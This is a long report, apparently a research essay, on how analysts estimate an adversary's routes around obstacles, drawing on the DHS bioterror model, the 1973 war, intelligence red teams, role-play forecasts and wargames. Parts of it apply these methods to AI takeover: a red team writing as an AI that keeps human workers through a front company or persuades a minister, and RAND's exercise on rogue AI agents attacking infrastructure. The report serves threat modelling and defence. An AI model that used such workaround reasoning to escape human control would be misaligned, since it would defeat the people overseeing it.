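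Carlsmith himself warned that readers might fail to take earlier stages into account, and that adding stages tends to lower the total. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen without passing through all six stages, and said he would add a percentage point or two for that. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that the framing may still push estimates down. Carlsmith asks what must happen for a catastrophe to occur, but one could also ask what must happen for humanity to make catastrophe extremely unlikely. If that takes five steps and each has an 80% chance, the probability of success is 33%. Carlsmith included a shorter version of his argument and a positively worded one in an appendix, though he doubted they did much to remove the bias. Trying both framings is still an easy check, because a person whose two answers don't add up to 100% has made a mistake.

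### An adversary chooses its route

An adversary makes decisions, so probabilities don't describe its behaviour the way they describe dice or earthquakes. Suppose it has three routes to its goal and can try only one. Route A would succeed with probability 0.1, route B with 0.2 and route C with 0.6. If it chose at random, its chance of success would be the average, 0.3. An adversary that knows these numbers will choose route C, so its chance is 0.6.

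The defenders now block most of route C, cutting its chance of success to 0.05. If the adversary chooses a route at random, the risk drops to about 0.12. But an informed adversary will switch to route B and still have a 0.2 chance of success. More work on route C would not reduce that chance, while cutting route B to 0.05 as well would reduce it to 0.1.

An analyst who expects the adversary to prefer route C can make a different mistake. Suppose the analyst gives route C a probability of 80% and the others 10% each. The calculated risk is 0.51 before the defence and, if the analyst leaves those percentages unchanged, only 0.07 afterwards. The analyst would then be assuming that the adversary will keep trying the route that the defenders have just blocked.

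In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of a terrorist attack. The model used an event tree, a diagram that follows an attack stage by stage from the decision to attack to its consequences. Experts supplied probabilities for the branches, including those where terrorists made a choice. In 2008, a National Research Council committee that had reviewed the model at DHS's request objected that this method was designed for natural disasters and engineering failures. For decisions this complex, the committee wanted the likelihood of each terrorist choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". It recommended that DHS stop basing decisions on the model until the department had corrected the faults.

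Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), all members of the committee, explained the objection with an analogy in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They imagined experts using the same method before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The experts would have given a small probability to attackers choosing the World Trade Center as a target and another to their choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the danger look insignificant.

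This is only partly convincing. If there are a hundred equally likely targets, it is correct to give each one a probability of 1%, as long as the analyst adds them up at the end instead of dismissing them one at a time. A more serious problem is that fixed probabilities don't change when the defence does. Brown, Carlyle and Wood argue in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the committee's report, that such probabilities "make no sense" when the attacker can watch the defender and react. They give an example with three possible attacks, each of which would do 10 units of damage to an undefended target. One defence leaves the first attack at 10 but cuts the others to 5 and 7. The average falls from 10 to about 7.3, so the defence looks useful if attacks are random. But an attacker who can see the defence and wants to do as much damage as possible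 will choose the first attack and still do 10 units, before counting any efforts to limit the damage afterwards.

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the same National Research Council report, proposed replacing the tree's chance points with decision points wherever the terrorists make a choice. At a decision point, the model selects the branch that best serves the terrorists' aims.

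DHS (2008) rejected much of the criticism. It said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions, and that experts disagreed about which method was best. It also argued that the committee's alternatives amounted to planning for the worst case, because they assumed an attacker who always knew which choice would do the most damage. DHS said that even the US government, with years of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict the results of an attack, so the models should use the results that the terrorists *expected*.

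That last point is a good one and applies equally to AI, since a system cannot choose the best route if it doesn't know which one is best. But DHS's reply doesn't solve the problem of fixed probabilities, because even an expert who thinks carefully about terrorists' aims would have to give a new answer whenever the defence changed. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, add that terrorists can look for information and research different attacks before they decide, so they may know things that the analysts don't.

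### Estimating what the adversary will choose

*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) describes a method between treating the opponent as a random hazard and assuming that it knows everything. The analyst takes one side's point of view and tries to solve the opponent's decision problem, while allowing for uncertainty about what the opponent wants, knows and can do.

Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, separate three kinds of uncertainty. For an AI adversary, they would be:

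- *Aleatory uncertainty*: whether a route would work once the AI had chosen it and people had chosen their defences.
- *Epistemic uncertainty*: what the AI wants, what resources it has and how likely it thinks each route is to succeed.
- *Concept uncertainty*: how it makes decisions. It might look for the best option, copy something it has seen before or choose partly at random.

The analyst begins by describing a range of possible adversaries and how probable each one is. A computer then draws one at random, works out which route that adversary would choose, and repeats this thousands of times. If 570 of every 1,000 simulated adversaries choose route B, the analyst gives route B a probability of 57%. This number is the output that the National Research Council asked for. Finally, the analyst compares the available defences by calculating

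V(d) = Σ π(a) u(d, a),

where π(a) is the probability that the adversary chooses route a, and u(d, a) is the average value to the defenders of using defence d against it. The sum covers all the routes, and the best defence is the one with the highest V. If the adversary can see the defence before choosing, the analyst has to work out π(a) again for each defence.

We can apply this to the three routes after the defenders have blocked most of route C. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the adversary knows about the new defence and takes route B, a 30% chance that it doesn't know and takes route C, and a 20% chance that it chooses at random. It then takes route B about 57% of the time, route C about 37% and route A about 7%. Its chance of success is 14%, compared with 20% for a fully informed adversary. Keeping the defence secret would lower that chance further, because an adversary that doesn't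 know about it would take route C and succeed only 5% of the time.

An attack tree can include this reasoning. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes a similar procedure, in which the analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, averaging over the possible outcomes at each chance point and taking the best option at each decision point. For an AI adversary, this should be the best option given what the system believes.

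Banks and colleagues think that classical game theory, the usual mathematics of conflict, often leads to pessimistic and expensive plans because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible. It also usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes. Their method avoids these assumptions but takes considerable effort, and they say that the opponent's likely choice is the hardest quantity to obtain. Intelligence agencies have some record of what terrorists have done, but nobody has a comparable record of AI systems trying to take power, so an analyst would have to guess most of the inputs. The method is still useful because it puts those guesses in writing, where a critic can change one and see how much the result changes.

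### What a failed search proves

All these calculations depend on knowing the workarounds. If a team has looked for a way past an obstacle and found nothing, the analyst can estimate the probability that one still exists with the formula from the first section, p(1 − d) / (1 − pd). Here p is the probability, before the search, that a workaround exists, and d is the chance that the team would find one if it existed.

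Suppose p is 0.5. A good team that would find an existing workaround 60% of the time lowers the probability to

0.5 × 0.4 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.29.

If a weak team that would find it only 20% of the time finds nothing, the probability falls to 0.44. If three such teams search independently and all find nothing, it falls to 0.34. If the teams share the same training and blind spots, the second and third add little.

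The formula also assumes that a team never reports a workaround that wouldn't work. Nobody can safely test most ideas about AI takeover, so false alarms are likely. If the good team would also report a workaround 20% of the time when none existed, its silence would lower the probability only to 0.33, and a report would raise it to 0.75 instead of 1.

Small differences at each obstacle become large ones when there are several. Suppose the adversary must get past four independent obstacles, each with a 50% chance of having a workaround, and that it will find and successfully use any workaround that exists. Its chance of success is 6% before anyone searches. If good teams examine all four obstacles and find nothing, it falls to 0.7%, but if weak teams do the same, it falls only to 3.9%. Both sets of teams would report that they had found no way through. To interpret that report, a reader needs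 an estimate of d, and the best way to get one is to test the teams on problems where somebody already knows a workaround.

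## How do intelligence red teams search for workarounds?

An analyst who cannot find a way round an obstacle can ask someone else to play the opponent and look for one. Intelligence agencies became much more interested in this approach after October 1973, when Egypt and Syria started a war that Israeli and American analysts had thought very unlikely.

### The surprise of October 1973

In June 1967, the Israeli air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground, and within days the Israeli army had taken the Sinai peninsula as far as the Suez Canal. Israeli military intelligence later settled on a view that Israelis called "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, analysts believed that Egypt would not attack until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and disable its main airfields, and that Syria would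 not attack without Egypt. Egypt lacked that air power, so the analysts concluded that neither country would start a war soon.

Egypt's weakness in the air was an obstacle only to defeating Israel outright. President Anwar Sadat knew the odds too. According to Gawrych, in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, he chose a strategy meant to bring political success without a military victory. Egyptian troops would cross the canal, take a strip of land about ten kilometres deep and hold it. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect a strip that narrow, so Egypt didn't need an air force equal to Israel's.

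The troops also had to get through a high sand rampart the Israelis had built along their bank of the canal. Tanks could not climb it, and the Israelis expected the Egyptians to need a day or more to breach it. But Egyptian engineers washed gaps in it with high-pressure water pumps and had tanks crossing within hours.

On 5 October, the day before the attack, Israeli military intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low" and even "lower than low". CIA analysts wrote in their bulletin for 6 October that a military initiative made little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for the Syrian president. Early that morning, new intelligence persuaded the head of Israeli military intelligence, Eliyahu Zeira, that war would begin at six in the evening, but it began at two in the afternoon, before Israel could call up its reserves in an orderly way.

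The Israeli government then expected to stop both invasions quickly and counterattack. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, the air force instead lost so many planes and pilots in less than a week that its chief pleaded for a ceasefire. Israel recovered and won on the battlefield, so its analysts had been right that Egypt could not defeat it. But Egypt later got all of Sinai back through a peace treaty, which Gawrych attributes to the shock of the war, Sadat's diplomacy and American mediation.

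The commission found that the analysts had received many warnings and explained them away. Egypt had massed more forces than ever before, but it had held exercises before, so the analysts took this for another one. They thought Syria's deployment was defensive. Zeira had promised the army that he would always give it enough warning to call up the reserves, and the army trusted him so completely that it made no detailed plan for a surprise attack on both fronts.

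Some people disagreed. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command gave his superior documents about Egyptian preparations for war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that an intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting that Syria would attack.

All this is clearer in hindsight, and the commission judged the warnings knowing that the war had happened. One failure also cannot show how often the conception had led analysts to the right answer in earlier years.

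### From devil's advocates to the Red Cell

Before the 1973 war, military intelligence was the only organisation in Israel that evaluated intelligence reports, so the army, the ministers and the prime minister all received the same opinion. After the war, military intelligence set up a small unit to argue against its own estimates, nicknamed *ipcha mistabra* (Aramaic for, roughly, "the opposite is more likely"). Such a unit does not guarantee that a country will avoid surprise, since Israel still had it when Hamas attacked in October 2023.

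An intelligence red team practises *devil's advocacy*, which means building the strongest possible case against the prevailing view. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where Pope Sixtus V gave an official the job in the late sixteenth century of collecting every argument against making a candidate a saint.

The United States tried to create something similar. William Colby had been director of central intelligence for a month when the war began. Three weeks later, he wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies must build "an automatic challenge" into their analysis. His staff agreed, but predicted in a memo that people would support the idea and then argue over how to carry it out.

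In 1974, Colby's staff tried a devil's advocate at a meeting of China specialists and on at least two other occasions. They also interviewed current and former intelligence managers, most of whom opposed making the role permanent. Some thought analysts and their supervisors should challenge one another while drafting a paper rather than wait for an outsider to do it. Others said people assigned to disagree drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a role. One official asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies did not believe. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for major estimates, wrote in a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy" that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it is rash to assume they always are.

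These are reasonable objections, but the managers were also judging a proposal to have somebody check their work. Colby's staff noticed that the options the managers liked best were generally the ones least likely to change anything. In February 1975, Colby received a compromise proposal. The officers in charge of each estimate would make sure it included dissenting views, and a senior official would act as devil's advocate only when an estimate was unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. There is no known record that he acted on it.

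The plan failed largely because almost everyone considered challenging the consensus part of every analyst's job, so nobody in particular had to do it. The agencies went on to try a review panel of outside experts and, in 1976, a bitter contest between government analysts and a team of outsiders. In 1982, the panel still described the record of devil's advocacy as mixed and recommended trying it on one or two subjects.

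The CIA got a permanent unit only after another disaster. Two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, ordered the agency to set up the Red Cell, which started work within days. He wanted it to write papers that would provoke thought, without claiming to give the agency's settled judgment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* lists two that are now public, including "What If Foreigners See the United States as an 'Exporter of Terrorism'?" from 2010. Unlike in 1974, the director had already decided to have such a unit. It was much like the one described in that year's more modest proposals, a small group outside the main analytic offices that worked on selected questions.

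The Red Cell had existed for about a year when American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A small group that writes about selected questions cannot check every estimate. In 2004, Congress required the intelligence agencies to make a person or office responsible for ensuring that they did "red team analysis" where appropriate.

### Writing as the opponent

Organisations use the term "red team" for many kinds of work. Mateski (2009), in *Red teaming*, collects nine definitions and finds that most involve taking either the adversary's perspective or a contrarian one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses "red team" only for a group that challenges its own organisation's plans and ideas, and calls a group that adopts the adversary's viewpoint a "red cell". Despite its name, the CIA's Red Cell is closer to the handbook's definition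 of a red team.

The method that the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* calls *red team analysis* is for taking the adversary's viewpoint, and its main purpose is to prevent mirror-imaging. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The organisers recruit people who know the opponent's circumstances, culture and way of thinking, and separate them from the analysts who wrote the existing estimate.
2. The team members put themselves in the opponent's position. They consider what the opponent wants, what information reaches it and what pressures it faces.
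3. They write down the questions the opponent would ask, in the first person: "What worries me most?" or "Whose advice would I trust?"
4. They write the papers that the opponent's own staff might write, recommending a course of action or announcing a decision. They leave out the usual caveats and do not seek agreement from other experts.
5. They give the papers to the analysts, who compare them with the existing estimate and look for evidence that the opponent is doing what the team proposed.

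A team doing this in the summer of 1973 might have written a memo to Sadat asking how much Egypt could achieve given that it could not match the Israeli air force. A natural answer is a short advance under missile cover. The Israeli analysts had instead asked when Egypt would be able to match the air force, which led them to expect Egypt to wait.

People who study AI takeover could do the same. Suppose an analyst believes that an AI system could not take power because it would need tens of millions of workers to keep it running. A red team would start from an adversary specification and write as the system: "I need these people to keep doing their jobs for ten years. Who pays them now? What would make them stop? Do they need to know whom they are working for?" Each answer suggests a possible workaround, which the analysts then have to check, because the red team's papers do not show that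 any of the workarounds would succeed. The papers are also vivid and free of caveats, so readers may find them more convincing than they should.

*Red Team Methodology*, a paper from the red team at Sandia National Laboratories, points out a more basic limit, which is that a team can portray only opponents whose knowledge and skills fall within its own. An organisation worried about a stronger opponent has to find another team or combine several. This is a serious problem if the opponent is an AI system more capable than anyone on the team. The system could presumably find any good workaround that the team finds, but a failed search by the team is much weaker evidence about what the system could find.

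### Other ways to challenge an estimate

Analysts use several other techniques that are easy to confuse with red team analysis. The table shows what each might have contributed in September 1973.

| Technique | What people do | A question for September 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Red team analysis | Take the opponent's place and write down what they would do | What can I, Sadat, achieve without a better air force? |
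| Devil's advocacy | Build the strongest case against the prevailing view | What is the best evidence that this exercise is cover for an attack? |
| Competing teams | Have two groups defend rival conclusions | Does the evidence fit better with Egypt waiting or with Egypt attacking this autumn? |
| Key assumptions check | List what must be true for the conclusion to hold, and question each item | Does Egypt need long-range air power to go to war? |
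| "What if" analysis | Assume that the event has happened and explain how | Egyptian troops are holding the east bank. How did they get there? |

The political scientist Micah Zenko also distinguishes red teams from competing teams. As the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Red Team* summarises his view, a competing team produces rival analysis but still sees the problem from its own side, whereas a red team looks for weaknesses to exploit from the adversary's point of view. A devil's advocate doesn't have to think like the opponent either, and can show that an estimate rests on poor evidence without finding a workaround.

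A *key assumptions check* takes an hour or two. The analysts write down their current conclusion and list every premise it depends on, including those they have never stated. For each premise, they ask why it must be true and whether it would hold in all conditions. They then keep only the premises the conclusion needs, and note what would make them doubt each one. For the conception, the list might have included "Egypt wants to defeat Israel outright", "only aircraft can protect troops from other aircraft" and "we will have time to call up the reserves". Analysts also routinely ask whether an assumption was true in the past but is less so now. The Agranat Commission thought the conception had become obsolete in this way.

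In *"what if" analysis*, the team starts with the event and works backwards to the present, describing in concrete terms what must have happened at each stage. It then lists signs that events were moving along this path. To explain Egyptian troops on the east bank, a team would have needed bridges, a way to keep Israeli aircraft away, a way through the rampart and a reason why Israel had not called up its reserves. Just before the war, an Israeli agent reported that 150 trucks had recently moved bridge parts. Analysts who already had bridges on their list would have been more likely to see what such a report meant.

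The method has a built-in bias, because people told to assume that something happened will nearly always find a story in which it did. Organisers should let the team report that it found no believable path, and should ask it which step was hardest to explain. If several teams struggle with the same step, it may be an obstacle to every route.

Red team analysis and "what if" analysis are probably the most useful techniques for finding workarounds, because both require people to describe a route. A key assumptions check is a good way to decide where they should look first. But the evidence for any of these techniques still comes more from examples than from tests. The UK Ministry of Defence suggests that red teaming could have improved British decisions before the Iraq War, which is plausible but impossible to check. RAND found that US agencies had made little effort to learn whether structured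 techniques improve their analysis.

### What a red team needs

*Independence* matters because a team that depends on the people it is reviewing has reasons to go easy on them. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) proposes rules for teams that advise company boards on large AI projects. He considers a team compromised if it reports to the person whose strategy it is examining, if managers can narrow its question or edit its findings, or if it would profit from the project going ahead. He acknowledges that nobody has tested his scheme and that a team may still come to depend on the organisation it reviews (known as capture). In disputes about AI takeover, an AI company may want to hear that its system is safe, while a group that campaigns about AI risk may want to hear that it is unsafe.

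How much access a red team should have depends on its job. Janssen says a team testing an organisation's own strategy should see contracts, technical plans and lists of known risks, and should report any refusal to share them as a finding. A team playing an opponent should know what the opponent could know and no more. If its members have read the defenders' secret plans, they may find routes that a real opponent would miss.

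People disagree about how much a red team needs to know about the opponent. The CIA's method calls for deep knowledge. Richard Shryock, who had led the American review of the 1973 failure, thought a fresh perspective mattered more. He wanted a challenger who did not share the analysts' preconceptions and did not read all the current intelligence. The two views are compatible if the team knows the opponent well but had no part in the estimate. A team studying AI takeover might include people who understand AI systems, computer security and how large organisations work, as long as they have not already taken a public position on the answer.

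The team also needs a question it can answer. *A Simple Handbook for Non-Traditional Red Teaming* (Kardos and Dexter, 2017) advises organisers to be clear about what they are testing, set suitable objectives, choose methods that will produce meaningful results and stay within their resources. "Could AI take over?" is too broad for a two-day exercise. A more manageable question is "Could a system with these abilities keep people working for it if the government ordered them to stop?"

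Formal red teams are expensive and slow to set up, so the Ministry of Defence now encourages everyone to use quick versions of the techniques in their daily work. It calls this a "red team mindset". The commission that investigated the mistaken intelligence on Iraq also warned American agencies not to rely on special offices alone. The habit is worth having, but it is a poor substitute for an outsider, because people seldom find the flaws in their own work. The managers of 1974 also wanted challenge to be part of everyday work, and they used this to argue against appointing anyone to do it.

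Even a good red team achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. An organisation can appoint a token dissenter, listen to the objections it expected and carry on as before. Israel had real dissenters in October 1973, but their superiors did not have to answer them. Janssen recommends that managers respond to a red team in writing, without changing its report, and that the board record its decision and reasons. If a red team proposes a way an AI system might get around an obstacle, the people who relied on that obstacle could likewise be required to explain why the workaround would fail, revise their estimate or take a precaution.

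Decision-makers can take a precaution without first agreeing that the red team is right. The Agranat Commission concluded that Israel's chief of staff should have recommended calling up some of the reserves at the start of the week before the 1973 war, and a much larger call-up by the morning of 5 October, even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear.

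## What does a wargame with a free-playing opponent reveal?

A red team that writes as the opponent also has to imagine how everyone else would react, whereas in a wargame other people play those roles. The opponent is *free-playing* if the person in that role can choose its moves instead of following a script. A free player who runs into an obstacle still wants to win, so they have a reason to look for a way round it.

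### Acting out a conflict

The best evidence that this helps comes from experiments by Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, and J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School. They took real conflicts that were obscure or disguised, and asked people to predict what the parties had decided by choosing from a list of three to six options.

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) had 22 groups of five people role-play a pay dispute between nurses and their managers. In each group, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They read a description of their own role and then an account of the dispute, and negotiated in character, usually for 45 minutes to an hour. If the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help. Green counted each group's decision as its forecast. Eighteen of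 the 22 groups chose the settlement that the real nurses and managers had reached.

Other participants read the same material and predicted what would happen. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, combined the results for eight conflicts, including a corporate takeover battle and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq and Syria prepared for war over the water of the Euphrates. The role-players, most of them students, were right about twice as often as game theorists or students using their own judgement. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, found that specialists in forecasting, conflict management and the subjects of the disputes did little better than guessing.

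A later experiment, *Role Thinking*, tested a simpler alternative to role-playing. Participants worked alone and thought about how each party would see the situation, which is what people usually mean by standing in someone else's shoes. This barely helped either.

| Method | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 8 | – | 28% |
| Unaided judgement, students | 8 | 354 | 31% |
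| Unaided judgement, experts | 8 | 106 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 8 | 101 | 31% |
| Imagining each party's view, students | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Imagining each party's view, naval postgraduates | 9 | 101 | 31% |
| Acting out the roles | 8 | 105 | 62% |

Accuracy varied widely between conflicts. Role-players were right 90% of the time about the Euphrates but only 29% of the time about a protest by Dutch artists, though students using their own judgement were right only 5% of the time about that protest. Taking the most common result from several role-plays of the same conflict was more accurate still, giving the correct outcome for seven of the eight conflicts.

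Green and Armstrong think that conflicts are too complicated to work through in one's head, because the parties act and react many times and change along the way. This fits the guessing games described earlier, in which most people thought only a step or two ahead. Role-players don't need to think ten moves ahead, because each only has to answer the last move, and later moves emerge from the negotiation.

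The result casts some doubt on the red team analysis described in the previous section, because a team that writes memos as the opponent does something close to imagining the other party's view. But Green and Armstrong asked people which decision was most likely, whereas a red team looks for decisions that the analysts have missed, and a memo could identify those even if it were a poor forecast.

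### How far to trust the experiments

Eight or nine conflicts is a small sample, and the researchers chose them. Role-players did better than game theorists on all eight. Green calculates that this would happen by chance only about four times in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, also checked whether the chosen conflicts were unusually hard to judge, and found that role-playing helped about as much with easy conflicts as with hard ones.

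The right answer was also sometimes unclear. Green asked five people to compare the listed decisions with what had actually happened, and for three of the eight conflicts most of them thought no option matched completely. He then had them score each option from 0 to 10 for how useful it would have been as a forecast. Forecasts from role-playing averaged 6.6, those from game theorists 4.3 and those from random choice 4.1, so the ranking stayed the same.

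The lack of independent replication is a bigger worry. Green and Armstrong produced nearly all of this evidence, and Armstrong's favourable review of the 2002 study covered work that included his own earlier data. Armstrong says openly that he told Green in advance that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' concerns. He expected reviewers to reject it because it challenged their beliefs, and he invited people who favour game theory to repeat the work. Green (2002) answered the published criticisms in *Embroiled in a conflict* and kept to his conclusion. Roles can also make people stubborn. *Wisdom of group forecasts* (Önkal, Sayım and Lawrence, 2012) reports a separate sales-forecasting experiment in which people given organisational roles clung to their scripts and agreed less with their group's forecast.

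For AI takeover, the most important limitation is that the players had to match their decision to an option on a list. The researchers drew up most of these lists after the conflicts had ended. The experiments show that role-playing helps people predict a choice among known possibilities, but they don't test whether it uncovers a possibility that nobody had listed. The parties to the conflicts were also people much like the players, and an AI system would not be like them.

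Even an accurate role-play is useless if people dismiss it. In the late 1990s, managers at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The behaviour was so different from what they expected of sensible competitors that they ignored it. This hurt the company, and one of the managers later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool* describes how senior American officers used role-playing to test whether to bomb North Vietnam. In their exercise, not bombing worked better than either limited or full-scale bombing, but the administration ignored the result.

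### The shallow harbour

The US Navy had practised an attack on Pearl Harbor long before Japan carried one out. In an exercise in February 1932, Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell took two aircraft carriers ahead of the main fleet and, at dawn on a Sunday, launched a surprise raid on Oahu, the Hawaiian island where the harbour is. The raid exposed gaps in the defences. But according to the US Army War College's journal War Room (2026), the umpires ruled that the raiders had suffered heavy losses and played down the damage ashore. In 1938, carrier aircraft under Vice Admiral Ernest King surprised Pearl Harbor again.

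By 1941, American officers knew that carriers could reach Hawaii, but they thought Pearl Harbor was shallow enough to protect the battleships from torpedoes dropped by aircraft. A torpedo dropped from a plane dives before it levels out. In the open sea, Japanese torpedoes plunged to about 150 feet, according to the Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum. The harbour was only about 40 feet deep, so an ordinary torpedo would have buried itself in the mud.

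The chief of naval operations told the commander of the Pacific Fleet in a letter of 15 February 1941 that the harbour's shallow water limited the need for anti-torpedo nets (Navy Department, *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)*, 1941). Nets would also have got in the way of ships in the crowded harbour. The local naval commander agreed and recommended against them.

There was already evidence that shallow water gave less protection than it seemed to. In November 1940, British planes had torpedoed Italian battleships at Taranto in water 60 to 75 feet deep. A wire from a drum on the aircraft held up the torpedo's nose as it fell, which stopped the torpedo diving too steeply. In June 1941, a further letter from the Navy Department warned that torpedoes could make much shallower dives than it had assumed and that depth alone might not keep an anchored ship safe, but Pearl Harbor still had no torpedo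 nets in December.

Japan found its own workaround. Engineers added wooden tail fins that steadied the torpedo in the air and broke off when it hit the water, and a mechanism to stop it rolling. Pilots practised dropping it from very low altitude. On 7 December, forty planes attacked with these torpedoes and hit four battleships, including the *Oklahoma*, which capsized.

The American officers were right about the depth of the harbour and how far a normal torpedo dived, but they wrongly treated the dive depth as fixed when an opponent had a strong reason to reduce it. Someone playing Japan in a wargame would have had the same reason, and might well have asked how to make a torpedo run in 40 feet of water. The game could not have answered that question, because finding out required dropping torpedoes into shallow water. An umpire who relied on the Navy's figures from February would have ruled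 that the attack failed.

The exercises are also easy to overrate in hindsight. In 1929, American carrier planes made an equally successful mock attack on the Panama Canal, which Japan never attacked. The exercises showed that both raids were possible, but they didn't show which one to expect.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US military ran Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops to try out new ways of fighting. The Blue side represented the United States. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine Corps lieutenant general, commanded the Red side, which represented a hostile country in the Persian Gulf.

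Blue had the technology to intercept Red's electronic communications or cut them off, so Van Riper stopped using them. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, launched aircraft with light signals instead of radio, and hid messages in the call to prayer. When Blue sent him an ultimatum, he attacked first. Red fired a barrage of missiles at the approaching fleet and sent in swarms of small boats, some of them packed with explosives. The fleet's defences could not cope with so many threats at once. Blue lost sixteen ships by some accounts and nineteen by others, including an aircraft carrier.

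The organisers then refloated the ships and carried on under tighter rules. They told Red to switch on its air-defence radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on the aircraft bringing Blue's troops ashore. Van Riper found that the exercise staff were overriding his orders to Red's forces. He stepped down as Red's commander, and Blue won.

The organisers had serious arguments in their defence. Thousands of real soldiers, sailors and airmen were waiting to take part, and General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that they would have learned nothing if the exercise had ended at the start. General William Kernan, who headed the command running the exercise, said that Red had played freely in some parts and under constraints in others so that the experiment could go ahead. Defenders also argued that the simulation had put the fleet unrealistically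 close to shore and misrepresented its defences. If so, Red's attack might have failed against a real fleet.

These are good reasons to restart an exercise, and even to doubt Red's first victory, but they don't make Blue's victory more credible. The organisers had forbidden the moves that beat Blue, so Blue's win showed only that its methods worked against an opponent who could not make them. The command's own report later acknowledged that the constraints had ended up scripting the outcome.

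### How umpires put an obstacle back

Umpires decide what each move in a wargame achieves, which is called *adjudication*. They may use dice, computer models, rulebooks or their own judgement. When a player finds a good workaround, the umpires can wrongly rule that it fails, sometimes without anyone noticing.

Organisers can forbid the move, as they did in 2002. Umpires can allow the move but rule that it achieved little, as they did with Yarnell's planes in 1932, or they can apply a rule that already assumes the obstacle holds. In other exercises, players choose from a menu of moves, so a workaround the designers didn't think of never comes up.

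Suppose that someone playing an AI system uses an ordinary-looking company to hire the workers the AI needs, and the umpire rules that the government discovers this and shuts the company down. That may well be realistic, but if the umpire's reason is that "governments can shut things down", the game has assumed what it was supposed to test. A better ruling would specify who notices, what they see and why they act on it, so that the player could try to counter each of these.

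Umpires can also be too generous. If the player says the AI persuades a minister, and the umpire allows it because the AI is very clever, the umpire has removed an obstacle without anyone working out how the AI would get past it.

Small biases of this kind compound, even if no single ruling looks outrageous. Suppose the player has one workaround for each of four obstacles, and each workaround would succeed 60% of the time, independently of the others. The true chance of getting past all four is 0.6⁴, or 13%. An umpire who allows each workaround only 40% of the time lowers the player's chance in the game to under 3%, and one who allows each 80% of the time raises it to 41%.

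A sudden defeat disrupts an exercise's timetable and training, so the umpires of 1932 and the organisers of 2002 did not necessarily set out to protect a favourite theory. Organisers often merge two decisions, whether a move would work and whether the exercise can continue if it does. If they made these decisions separately, they could refloat the fleet for training and still record that Red had sunk it.

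### One game and many games

If Red wins a game and specialists who check its moves afterwards agree that each one would work, the game has shown that a route to victory exists, even if the player was unusual or the timing was lucky.

A single game is very weak evidence of how likely the route is to succeed. If Red's chance of winning each game were only 20%, it would still win the first game one time in five. A defeat is just as hard to interpret. If Red's chance of winning each game were 53%, it would still lose four games in a row about 5% of the time, so four straight defeats cannot rule out that Red is as strong as Blue. After 43 straight defeats, the same calculation puts an upper limit of about 7% on Red's chance of winning each game.

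Even that figure would measure only how often these players win under these rules. Real adversaries may be better or worse than the players, and they may never try. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, point out in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that games give players a strong bias towards action, whereas real leaders often do nothing. They also looked at wargames that claimed to test specific hypotheses, as an experiment would, and found that most had too few runs or controls to support their conclusions.

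### Who plays the AI?

These lessons apply directly to exercises about AI, where the organisers often have no one play the AI. Many of these are *tabletop exercises*, in which people talk through a crisis.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. In each two-hour run, 10 to 16 participants, including current and former officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading round the world and taking over factories.

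The exercise revealed gaps in the government's plans. Participants realised that their responses would be incompatible depending on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if an AI had, they wanted China's help to contain it. They also discovered that they didn't know which systems they could switch off, or how, and some worried that they would have no trustworthy way to communicate.

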